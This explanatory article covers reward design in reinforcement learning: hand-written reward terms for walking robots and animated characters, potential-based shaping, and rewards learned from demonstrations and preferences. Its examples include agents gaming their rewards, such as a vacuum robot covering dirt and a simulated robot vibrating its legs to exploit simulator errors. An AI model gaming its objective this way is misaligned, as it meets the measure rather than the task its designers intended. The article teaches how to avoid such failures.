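# Hand-written rewards and rewards learned from demonstrations and rankings

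## What is a reward function, and why does writing one take knowledge of the task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. A reward function is the rule that gives a score to each state or action. The agent tries actions, receives scores, and over many attempts learns to make their sum as large as it can. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Go, fly stratospheric balloons and make robots walk.

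Most research papers take their reward functions from a standard benchmark, but anyone who applies the method to a new task has to write one. Roy (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this approach looks attractive at first. A reward is like the score in a game, so the designer doesn't have to know how to play well, only how to tell a good result from a bad one. For the same reason, the agent can become better at the task than its designer. But the designer has to express that judgment as a formula that works in every situation the agent gets into, including those that nobody thought of.

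### A robot told to walk

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, in simulation to walk at whatever speed an operator commands. Fifty times a second, the robot's controller receives readings of the *state*: how fast the body is moving and turning, which way is down, where each joint is, and how high the ground is at 108 nearby points. These readings give only a partial view of the state, since they leave out things like the friction of the ground. The controller responds with an *action*, here a target position for each joint. The *policy* is the rule that determines the action from the state. Here it is a neural network, which training adjusts. One run in the simulator lasts up to twenty seconds and produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of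 up to about a thousand states and actions. A *segment* is part of a trajectory.

The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main one measures how well the robot keeps to the commanded speed:

exp(−*e*² / 0.25)

where *e* is the gap, in metres per second, between the velocity the operator asked for and the velocity the robot has. A robot with no error scores 1. If the command is 0.75 metres per second, a robot that is 0.25 too slow scores about 0.78, and one that stands still scores about 0.11.

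A single step matters little. What the policy learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

*R* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Rudin and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 percent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. Even this one setting shapes the behaviour, because it determines how much a future stumble counts against a current action.

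The speed term gives useful information at every step. A *sparse reward* is given only for success, for example 1 if the robot reaches the far side of the terrain and 0 otherwise. It is far easier to write but can be hopeless to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows why with a toy problem. The agent faces a row of *n* switches, flips one at a time, and receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With forty switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts out flipping at random will in practice never see any reward but −1, and has nothing to learn from. In the paper's experiment, a standard algorithm reached its limit much earlier, at thirteen switches. If the reward instead depends on how many switches are still wrong, every correct flip raises it immediately and the problem becomes easy.

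Adding guidance of this kind is called *reward shaping*. It works on the switches because progress there is easy to see. But Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier group that needed a reward with five fairly complicated terms, carefully weighted against each other, to get a robot arm to stack one brick on another.

### Four ways for a reward to go wrong

In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) argue that designing a reward is a serious obstacle, because it often takes "a lot of task-specific prior knowledge" and a small change in the numbers can produce very different behaviour. They attribute the difficulty to four problems.

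One is reward hacking, where the agent collects a high reward without doing the intended task. Their example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when all the dirt is gone. The robot detects dirt only through a camera, so covering the dirt earns the same reward as removing it. Nothing has malfunctioned. The designer wanted a clean floor but wrote a reward for a floor that looks clean to the camera, and the difference only shows once an agent searches for the easiest way to earn the reward.

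Shaping, which means adding rewards to guide the agent, can also cause mistakes because it changes what the agent is rewarded for. When Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a bicycle in 1998, they added a reward for progress towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the progress reward on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced bugs of this sort to shaping rewards that lack a particular form. In the safe form, the designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds a reward of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for a move from *s* to *s*′. The agent then gains reward by riding towards the goal and loses it by riding away, so a full loop earns nothing (leaving discounting aside). This fixes the looping, but the designer still has to choose the potential, and for that needs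 a way to measure closeness to the goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues instead left the reward sparse, though someone still has to write the test for success. Their method replays a failed attempt as though the place where it ended had been the goal, which gives the agent some successes to learn from. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method did better with sparse rewards than with shaped ones, and they took this as a sign of how hard good shaping is in practice.

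Some events are so bad that no finite penalty seems right. Wirth and colleagues give the example of cancer treatment, where a patient's death should be avoided above all else. But an infinite penalty would leave the algorithm unable to tell good treatments from terrible ones, because every treatment carries some risk of death and so would have an expected return of minus infinity. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng therefore chose finite rewards in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009). In their simulation of a thousand patients on six monthly doses of chemotherapy, a death had a reward of −60 and a cure had a reward of +15. On those two figures alone, four cures cancel out one death. Oncologists would probably not defend that trade-off, but any pair of finite numbers implies one. The walking robot has a milder version of the problem. When ANYmal's body hits the ground, the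 simulator resets it, so the robot loses the rewards it would have gone on to receive. That loss is also finite, so other rewards can outweigh it.

The most ordinary of the four is the trade-off between objectives. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes it in current work on two-legged robots, where designers who want an energy-efficient gait usually add penalties for effort and must tune each penalty's weight against speed and balance. If the weight is too high, the walking suffers. With the numbers above, a robot that walks exactly as commanded earns 1 per step from the speed term and a robot that stands still earns about 0.11, so standing still earns more overall once the effort penalty for walking is 0.9 per step higher than for standing. The designer may know that both speed and economy matter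 but have no idea how many joules a tenth of a metre per second is worth. Wirth and colleagues note that the experimenter then has to try different weights and look at the results.

### What the designer has to know

A method that learns the reward from data may replace only some of the things that go into a formula like ANYmal's, so it helps to distinguish them.

The designer of a reward function first has to decide what to measure. One term in Rudin and colleagues' reward counts collisions. To write it, they had to decide that a knee or shank touching something is a collision, as is a foot touching a vertical surface, while the body touching the ground is a crash. *CARO* (2026), a more recent system for four-legged robots, has fourteen reward terms, including one that penalises the body for leaving a height of 0.36 metres, a target that only makes sense for a robot of a certain size. The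 agent is free to ignore anything the designer leaves out. In Rudin and colleagues' experiments, the ANYmal robot always settled into a trot, but it often dragged a leg or carried its body oddly high or low, and they had to retune the reward weights before they could put a policy on the real robot.

It is often easy to tell whether a quantity should be rewarded or penalized, but the answer depends on the task. Bobbing up and down is a fault in a walking robot but the goal of a jumping one. Sometimes the sign of the reward also depends on a threshold. Rudin and colleagues wanted longer steps, so their reward takes the time each foot spends in the air and subtracts half a second, so that a longer swing earns reward and a shorter one loses it. Choosing half a second takes knowledge of walking, and of this robot, that the instruction to walk at a given speed does not contain.

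The designer must also decide how much each quantity counts. The weights in ANYmal's reward run from 0.00002 for joint torque to 4 for vertical speed. Part of that spread comes from units, since squared torques are large numbers, but part comes from judgment, which does not transfer well between robots. Rudin and colleagues had to lower the torque penalties for the Unitree A1, which is a quarter as heavy as ANYmal. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), which covers seven ANYmal and Unitree robots, still keeps the weights from each robot's own tuned configuration.

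Finally, the designer may need to know which intermediate steps lead to the goal. The reward for ANYmal did not have to specify a gait. But when Rudin and colleagues tried their set-up on Cassie, a two-legged robot, Cassie did not learn to walk until they added a reward for standing on a single foot. Anyone who has watched a person walk could suggest that reward. For a task that nobody has yet seen done well, the designer may have no such hint to give, and Andrychowicz and colleagues list this as a limit of shaping.

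### Showing and comparing instead of writing

A person who cannot write any of this down may still be able to show what they want or recognise it. Three kinds of data rely on these abilities.

A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of a person, an animal or another agent doing the task, well or badly. Learning a reward from demonstrations means the designer does not have to choose its terms and weights. Unlike a hand-written reward, though, it requires someone or something that can already do the task in a form the robot can use. Nobody walks the way ANYmal does, so an engineer would have to steer the robot by hand, build another controller to imitate, or record a dog and fit its movements to the robot's legs. Fitting movements to a different body can lose some of their useful properties. Choi and colleagues point out that copying human joint movements does not make a humanoid robot as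 energy-efficient as a person, partly because elastic tendons supply some of the power in a human leg.

A *preference* is a judgment that one trajectory is better than another, but not by how much. For example, a person watches two clips of the robot walking and picks the better one. Wirth and colleagues consider this the least demanding kind of comparison for the person. Comparing two individual actions requires predicting where each will lead, whereas the person can see the outcome of a whole trajectory. But learning from preferences is harder for the algorithm. If a viewer rejects a ten-second clip because of one stumble, the algorithm receives five hundred states and only one judgment, and has to infer which part of the clip was at fault. It also has to allow for viewers' mistakes and for pairs with no right answer, as when the robot walks faster in one clip and more smoothly in the other.

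*Ranked data* consists of trajectories ordered by quality. Any ranking can be split into pairwise preferences, so a ranking of ten trajectories gives forty-five pairs. A learning algorithm can look for a reward function that scores the better trajectory in each pair higher. Ranking requires a person to keep more trajectories in mind at once than comparing two does, and to place them consistently. Numerical ratings can also be converted to preferences. They hold more information than comparisons, but Wirth and colleagues doubt that people can supply the extra information reliably.

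None of these requires anyone to decide how many points to deduct for a stumble. Wirth and colleagues present preferences as a way to avoid arbitrary reward values and trade-offs fixed in advance, and to make reinforcement learning usable by people who are not experts. But *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that robot rewards richer than a plain success signal have so far depended on large sets of demonstrations, pretraining on internet data, human annotation or hand engineering, and that these are not generally available. Writing a formula takes knowledge of the task, but an engineer can then read it line by line and change a single term. A reward learned from recordings or judgments may capture qualities that nobody managed to express in a formula, such as what makes a gait look natural, but it usually takes the form of a neural network,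 which has no single line that sets the penalty for a stumble. How the two compare depends on how much data the learning takes, and on how much the designer still needs to know about the task to choose what to record and whom to ask.

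## What goes into a hand-written reward for a robot or an animated character?

The walking reward that Rudin and colleagues published has nine terms. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a Unitree A1 on a longer version with fifteen terms, as a baseline for their own method in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. Two terms reward the robot for following the operator's commands. The other thirteen are *style terms*, which concern how it moves, and most of them discourage something a robot tends to do when rewarded only for speed.

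| Purpose | What the term measures | Scale | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following commands | Match to the commanded velocity | 1.0 | Walking too slowly, too fast or the wrong way |
| | Match to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | Veering off course |
| Keeping the body steady | Vertical speed, squared | −2 | Hopping and bobbing |
| | Speed of rolling and pitching | −0.05 | Rocking |
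| | Tilt of the body | −0.01 | Leaning |
| Moving smoothly | Joint torque | −0.00001 | Wasted effort |
| | Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | Jerking and vibrating |
| | Change in the action since the last step | −0.01 | Twitchy commands to the motors |
| Protecting the hardware | Joint angle below its lower limit | −10 | Bending a joint too far one way |
| | Joint angle above its upper limit | −10 | Bending it too far the other way |
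| | Torque above the motor's limit | −0.0002 | Overloading the motors |
| | Contact force above a limit | −1 | Stamping |
| Avoiding accidents | Contacts by parts other than the feet | −1 | Crawling on the knees, bumping into things |
| | Early end of the run | −0.5 | Falling |
| Looking right | Time the feet spend in the air | 1.0 | Shuffling |

The scales range from 10 down to 0.00000025, a factor of forty million, but a large scale does not make a term important. The two terms with a scale of 10 add no penalty until a joint passes its limit, which never happens when the robot walks normally.

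The two versions of the reward also differ in some of their numbers, though engineers trained walking robots with both. In the nine-term version, the penalty for a collision is a thousandth of the reward for one step at perfect speed. In the fifteen-term version, the penalty equals that reward.

### When standing still pays better

Suppose the operator asks for 1 metre per second, straight ahead. In the longer version the speed term is exp(−*e*), where *e* is again the gap between the commanded velocity and the actual one. A robot that walks as commanded receives 1.0 per step, and one that stands still receives exp(−1), about 0.37. Both receive the full 0.5 for not turning. Ignoring the bonus for long footsteps, walking scores higher than standing still only if its penalties exceed those of standing still by less than 0.63 per step.

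A single fault can cancel out 0.63 of reward. A knee on the ground subtracts 1. A body that rises or drops at 0.56 metres per second subtracts about 0.63, and so does a joint 3.6 degrees past its limit. Early in training, a robot is likely to do all of these whenever it tries to move, so it may learn to stand still before it discovers that a clean walk would earn more reward.

Even for a robot that already walks well, raising one penalty weight slightly can make the best policy stand still rather than walk a little slower. If the penalties grow in proportion to speed and total 0.60 at full speed, walking as commanded earns 0.40 and standing earns 0.37, so the best policy walks. If they total 0.65, walking earns 0.35 and the best policy stands still. No speed in between is best, because with this speed term each extra bit of speed earns more than the last.

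The shape of the speed term also matters. With the nine-term version's exp(−*e*² / 0.25), standing still under the same command earns only 0.02, so walking can incur penalties of up to 0.98 before standing still scores better. But that curve is flatter far from the target. Speeding up from a standstill to 0.1 metres per second adds 0.02 to the reward, compared with 0.04 under the other formula, so the robot gets a weaker signal when it first starts to move.

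An engineer could avoid all this by dropping the style terms. Escontrela and colleagues tried that in simulation, and the A1 followed its commands closely, moving at 0.82 metres per second when asked for 0.8 and 1.61 when asked for 1.6. But it moved by vibrating its legs at high speed, which works only because the simulator models some of the physics incorrectly, and the motion was too violent to try on the real robot. Its cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed, was 14.0 at the slowest command and 5.2 at the fastest, compared with about 1.5 and 1.4 with the thirteen style terms. The robot trained with the style terms followed commands somewhat less accurately, walking at 0.88 when asked for 0.8. Escontrela and colleagues then replaced all thirteen terms with a reward learned from 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd's recorded movements.

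### Copying a recorded motion

Style is often the main goal in character animation, and penalties are a clumsy way to describe it. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepMimic* that simulated characters rewarded only for forward progress tend to develop lopsided gaits and needless arm movements. Penalties for effort or hard impacts take a lot of insight to design and often help only modestly.

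Their reward compares the character with a reference motion, which can be a motion-capture recording of an actor or a sequence that an animator has drawn. At every step, the formula checks the simulated body against the matching moment of the reference:

*r* = 0.65 *r*(pose) + 0.10 *r*(velocity) + 0.15 *r*(hands and feet) + 0.10 *r*(centre of mass)

Each of the four terms has the form exp(−*k* × squared error), so a perfect match scores 1 and the term falls towards 0 as the error grows. A larger scale *k* makes it fall faster. The last column below gives the error at which each term drops to 0.37 if only one joint, hand or foot is off.

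| Term | Weight | Scale *k* | What the error adds up | Error that leaves 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.65 | 2 | Angles of all joints | 41 degrees |
| Velocity | 0.10 | 0.1 | Turning speeds of all joints | 3.2 radians per second |
| Hands and feet | 0.15 | 40 | Positions of two hands and two feet | 16 centimetres |
| Centre of mass | 0.10 | 10 | Position of the body's centre of mass | 32 centimetres |

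The recording shows what a good cartwheel looks like, so the designer no longer has to describe one. But the designer still decides which differences from the recording count, how much each one counts and how large an error is tolerable. The scale for hands and feet is strict because a hand 16 centimetres out of place in a cartwheel, for example, may miss the ground.

If the character also has a task, the designer adds a second hand-written reward with its own weight. For walking in a chosen direction, Peng and colleagues use a term that falls when the character is slower than the target speed but not when it is faster. For kicking a target, the reward is 1 after a hit and exp(−4*d*²) before it, where *d* is the distance in metres from the foot to the target. The 20-centimetre threshold for a hit also had to be chosen by hand.

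The constants in the imitation reward suit some bodies and motions better than others. The pose term adds up errors over all joints. If every joint is off by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), DeepMimic's humanoid, which has 12 joints, earns 0.38 on this term, while the paper's dragon, which has 31, earns 0.08. The position terms have a similar problem with size, because a 16-centimetre error matters much more for a small character than for a giant. The velocity term has trouble with fast motions, because errors in speed can be much larger in a spinning kick than in a stroll.

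How much retuning is needed in practice depends on the motion. Peng and colleagues give a single set of weights and scales for four characters (a humanoid, the Atlas robot, a T-Rex and the dragon), and all four learned to walk with at least 97 percent of the maximum return. But *Residual Force Control for Agile Human Behavior Imitation and Extended Motion Synthesis* (2020), which used the same four terms for a baseline, changed the weights to get the best results. It cut the pose weight from 0.65 to 0.3 and raised the weight for hands and feet from 0.15 to 0.5.

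In *MimicKit*, a software toolkit for this kind of training, DeepMimic's first author more recently ran the method five times on each of eleven motions (Peng, 2025). The average position error was under 1 centimetre for walking but 14 centimetres for a cartwheel, and the cartwheel results varied widely between runs. Peng attributes this to the difficulty of making a single hand-designed reward work consistently across diverse motions. A method that learns the tracking reward reduced the cartwheel error to under 2 centimetres, but its error on running was 16.5 centimetres, compared with 1.3 for the hand-written reward.

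Those runs left out a rule that normally stops a run when the character's pose strays too far from the recording. Peng reports that using the rule generally improves accuracy and consistency a great deal. So some of what the designer knows about the task never appears in the reward formula. The original DeepMimic had two such rules. It started each run at a random moment of the recording, so the character experienced the middle of a backflip long before it could jump into one. It also ended the run, with no further reward, when the head or torso touched the ground. Without these rules, the character often failed to learn the harder kicks and flips.

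### Hints that leave the goal alone

Style terms are supposed to change which behaviour earns the most reward. Other terms only help the agent find behaviour that the task reward already favours, and a designer would like a guarantee that these do no harm. Ng and colleagues proved one for potential-based terms, which add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from state *s* to state *s*′. For any potential Φ the designer picks, the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward.

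The reason becomes clear when one adds up the extra rewards over a run, discounting them as usual. For the first three steps they are:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potentials in the middle form a telescoping sum: each appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After *T* steps, γ^*T* Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state where a run can end, the added reward for a finished run totals −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

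A University of Toronto lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues uses a small example to show how other bonuses go wrong. A bicycle moves along a row of four places that leads to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every move forward. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so riding one place forward and back again earns 1. With no discounting, another round trip always increases the total reward, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

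The safe version gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still gains 3, but a move back loses 3. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything. The reward for Randløv and Alstrøm's looping bicycle had no such penalty for driving away from the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of bonus on an agent that must cross a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only a small area around itself. One bonus rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. By their calculation, an agent that moves back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares collects a discounted total of about 2.0 from this bonus, comparable to what it would get by reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

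The experiment also shows that the choice of potential affects how much shaping helps. In one version of the grid, a line of lava with a single gap lies between the agent and the goal. The agent learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, since the straight line often leads into the lava. Both potentials satisfy the theorem, but the designer needs a map of the obstacles to write the better one.

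The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it must also be 0 in the lava, because the run ends there too. Halfway along, stepping into the lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and gives the agent a reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. The potential adds the same total reward over a run whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and an agent that dies never gets the reward for arriving, so the lava is never the best choice. An agent that has barely begun to train hasn't learned this yet, and the theorem covers only the best policy, not the agent's behaviour while it is learning.

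The best potential would be the highest return the agent can still get from each state. Ng and colleagues note that this would make learning easy, but a designer who knew it would already have solved most of the problem, so in practice the designer estimates it. For a grid where a move goes astray one time in five, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8. For a grid where the agent had to collect flags in a set order, they combined the number of flags it still needed with a guess at the length of the whole trip. The theorem also assumes the potential stays the same throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods whose guidance changes or adapts as the agent learns, and for these the guarantee needs further conditions.

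Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, taught a simulated humanoid to run with eight basic reward terms. They then added three common hints: keep the trunk upright, hold the body 0.6 metres off the ground, and keep the legs symmetrical and pointing forward. In one set of runs they rewarded the robot for having good posture, and in another they used the same formulas as potentials and rewarded it for improving its posture. The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but they worked over a much wider range of weights, which made them easier to tune. When the robot was rewarded for posture directly, it quickly collected nearly all of that reward, apparently running somewhat less well as a result.

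Jeon and colleagues had to depart from the theorem to get this result, because training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula. They set the factor to 1 there, which gives up the exact guarantee. With the eight basic terms alone, the humanoid ran with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of hint corrected this. A true potential cannot change which gait is best, so the inward-turned gait was probably a suboptimal one that training had got stuck in, though the missing discount leaves some room for doubt.

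Most of the thirteen style terms in the walking reward would not work as potentials. A torque penalty, for example, is meant to make a gentle gait score higher than a violent one that follows commands slightly better. If the penalty were written as a potential, the violent gait would still score higher.

### How long are current rewards?

Designers have often used more than twenty terms in rewards for humanoid robots, according to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025). The reward for *CARO*, the four-legged system from 2026, has fourteen. The purposes of the terms have changed little since Rudin and colleagues' reward. *No More Marching* (2025), which trains a humanoid to step to a nearby spot and face a given way, still divides its reward into terms for task progress, terms for a natural gait, and a group of terms for efficiency,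 smoothness and hardware safety.

Several groups have tried to write shorter rewards. Seo and colleagues added a term only when they needed it and ended up with fewer than ten. Two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, receive reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting their feet to a suitable height and not falling. They are penalised for a leaning torso, an extreme pose, crossed or splayed feet and abrupt changes of action. Seo and colleagues used nearly the same terms for both robots and three learning algorithms, and the resulting policies worked on the real robots.

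The short list of reward terms depends on other parts of the training setup. A run ends as soon as anything but a foot touches the ground. The algorithm also learns from a mirror image of the robot's experience, which encourages a symmetrical walk without a reward term for symmetry. The penalties start out light and grow as the robot stays up for longer, so that heavy penalties on its first attempts at walking don't teach it to stand still. Engineers can also try many settings in a day because training takes fifteen minutes on a single graphics card, and the short list gives them fewer weights to tune.

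Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, built a short reward in which standing still earns nothing by design. They wanted a humanoid that could eventually learn outside the simulator, where it has no direct measurement of its own speed but does have a sensor for acceleration. Their main term is

*a*(2*g* − *a*) / *a*²(max)

where *a* is the robot's acceleration, *g* is the acceleration it needs to reach the commanded speed, and *a*(max) is the largest acceleration that the designers allow. A robot that doesn't move has *a* = 0 and earns exactly zero. The term is largest when *a* equals *g*, and falls back to zero when the robot accelerates twice as hard as it should.

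A robot already walking at the right speed doesn't need to accelerate, so this term alone would not reward it for continuing. A second term therefore rewards it for holding its speed, which is estimated by adding up its past accelerations. The remaining terms penalize falling and encourage an upright trunk, an upper body near its normal pose, and gentle turning and actions.

In simulation, both the G1 and the T1 needed 12 to 14 minutes of experience to learn to walk with this reward. Bohlinger and Peters, too, supplied knowledge outside the reward. They made the joints stiff, so that each action's effect was easier to predict, and they used mirrored experience as Seo and colleagues had. Without those two measures, only half the runs produced a walking robot within 83 minutes. They have not yet tried the reward on a physical robot, where they expect errors in the acceleration sensor to build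 up in the speed estimate.

The shortest recent example, *OmniRetarget* (2025), returns to copying recorded motion. It trains humanoids to carry objects and climb over things with only five reward terms, and the policies transferred to a real robot without any tuning. Earlier systems of this type needed many extra terms, such as one for how long each foot stays on the ground, because fitting a person's movements to a robot's body had introduced errors into the recordings. Feet slid along the floor or sank into it, and the extra terms had to stop the robot from copying these faults. *OmniRetarget* removes the errors while preparing the data, so the reward doesn't have to correct for them.

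## How much work is hand-writing a reward, and how often does it go wrong?

A published reward is usually the last of several versions, and papers rarely describe the earlier ones. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. This means writing a formula, training an agent, watching what it does, changing the formula and training again. Designers catch many mistakes this way, but each revision requires another training run, and they can correct only the mistakes they notice.

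### Thirty experts on a small grid

To observe the process directly, Booth and colleagues gave thirty people a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls in between. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

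A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The score would have worked as a reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97 percent of participants added guidance, for example by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty.

The participants, mostly graduate students at four American research universities, had all studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Anyone whose agent finished in the top ten got a $10 bonus. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

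Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy for the task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, 14 did. The other 16 participants, or 53 percent, had written a reward that would produce the wrong behaviour even if the agent learned perfectly. The layout changed at random with each new agent, so a participant who trained only a few may never have seen the difficult one.

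One participant's reward shows how this happens:

| State | The score used as a reward | The participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, that being hungry and thirsty is worst, and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. This is a sensible ranking of states, but the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

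A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on a four-by-four grid. At the water, the agent earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 when thirst returns, an average of a little under 0.2 per step. On a successful trip to the food, it earns 2.7 walking there and about 10 eating until thirst returns, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On six trips out of ten, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food.

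Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants, when talking through their choice of reward values, weighed how good each state was by itself. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, though the algorithm maximises the sum. Booth and colleagues consider judging states by themselves the main reason so many of the rewards were wrong.

### A reward that works with one algorithm

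Even a reward that describes the task correctly may help one algorithm much more than another. To measure this, Booth and colleagues gave each of the reward's four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each with a simple algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

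The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward kept the agent fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 with 0.99.

They repeated the comparison with four algorithms and 107 rewards that the participants wrote, all valid at least in the easy layouts. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 was the plain score.

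Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it works well with the designer's own algorithm and settings but badly with others. To look for overfitting, they took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, and tested all of their rewards with three algorithms at standard settings. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that kept an agent fed for 138,000 of a million steps and submitted one that kept it fed for 1,000 with the same algorithm.

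The participants' bonus depended on one combination of reward, algorithm and settings, so they had no reason to look for a reward that worked with other algorithms or settings. The 68 percent therefore doesn't mean that they chose badly for their own agents. Overfitting matters when somebody else reuses the reward, or when researchers use it to compare a new algorithm with the one it was tuned for.

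### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Designers might go wrong more often in an hour on a toy problem than in research they publish. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 published papers and examines the rewards in ten of them closely. Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. Eight teams explained how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error.

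Knox and colleagues compared the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return.

The mistake is easy to make when the reward function rewards progress at every step. Knox describes one of the seven rewards in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on this work. It gives 1 for each step at 80 kilometres per hour and −10 for a collision, so eleven steps at that speed outweigh a collision.

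The other two rewards score the parked car higher, but they still tolerate a lot of crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculated the point at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

*G*(parked) = *p* *G*(arrives) + (1 − *p*) *G*(crashes)

Here *G* is the return of a trip and *p* is the share of trips that end safely. One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. If we ignore the small per-step penalty and give the parked car a return of 0, *p* is 10/11, so ten safe crossings make up for one crash.

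Knox and colleagues converted these points into kilometres per collision and compared them with figures for American drivers. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score higher by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. If arriving earns 1 and the designer wants at most one crash in a million trips, the penalty for a crash has to be about a million. An agent that has barely learned to drive would then score highest by never moving, like the walking robot that stands still to avoid penalties. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

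They also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving as well as the outcome, for example by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty also applies when a car moves over to give a pedestrian more room. Eight of the papers they studied closely gave such hints about how to drive, and none of the eight separated the hints from the actual goal or used a form of shaping known to leave the best policy unchanged. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that work on autonomous driving put too little emphasis on designing the reward.

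The crash test also shows an advantage of writing a reward by hand. Anyone with the formula can calculate the return of an imagined trip without training an agent. Knox and colleagues note that the same comparison can test a learned reward, but only a formula shows which term causes a problem.

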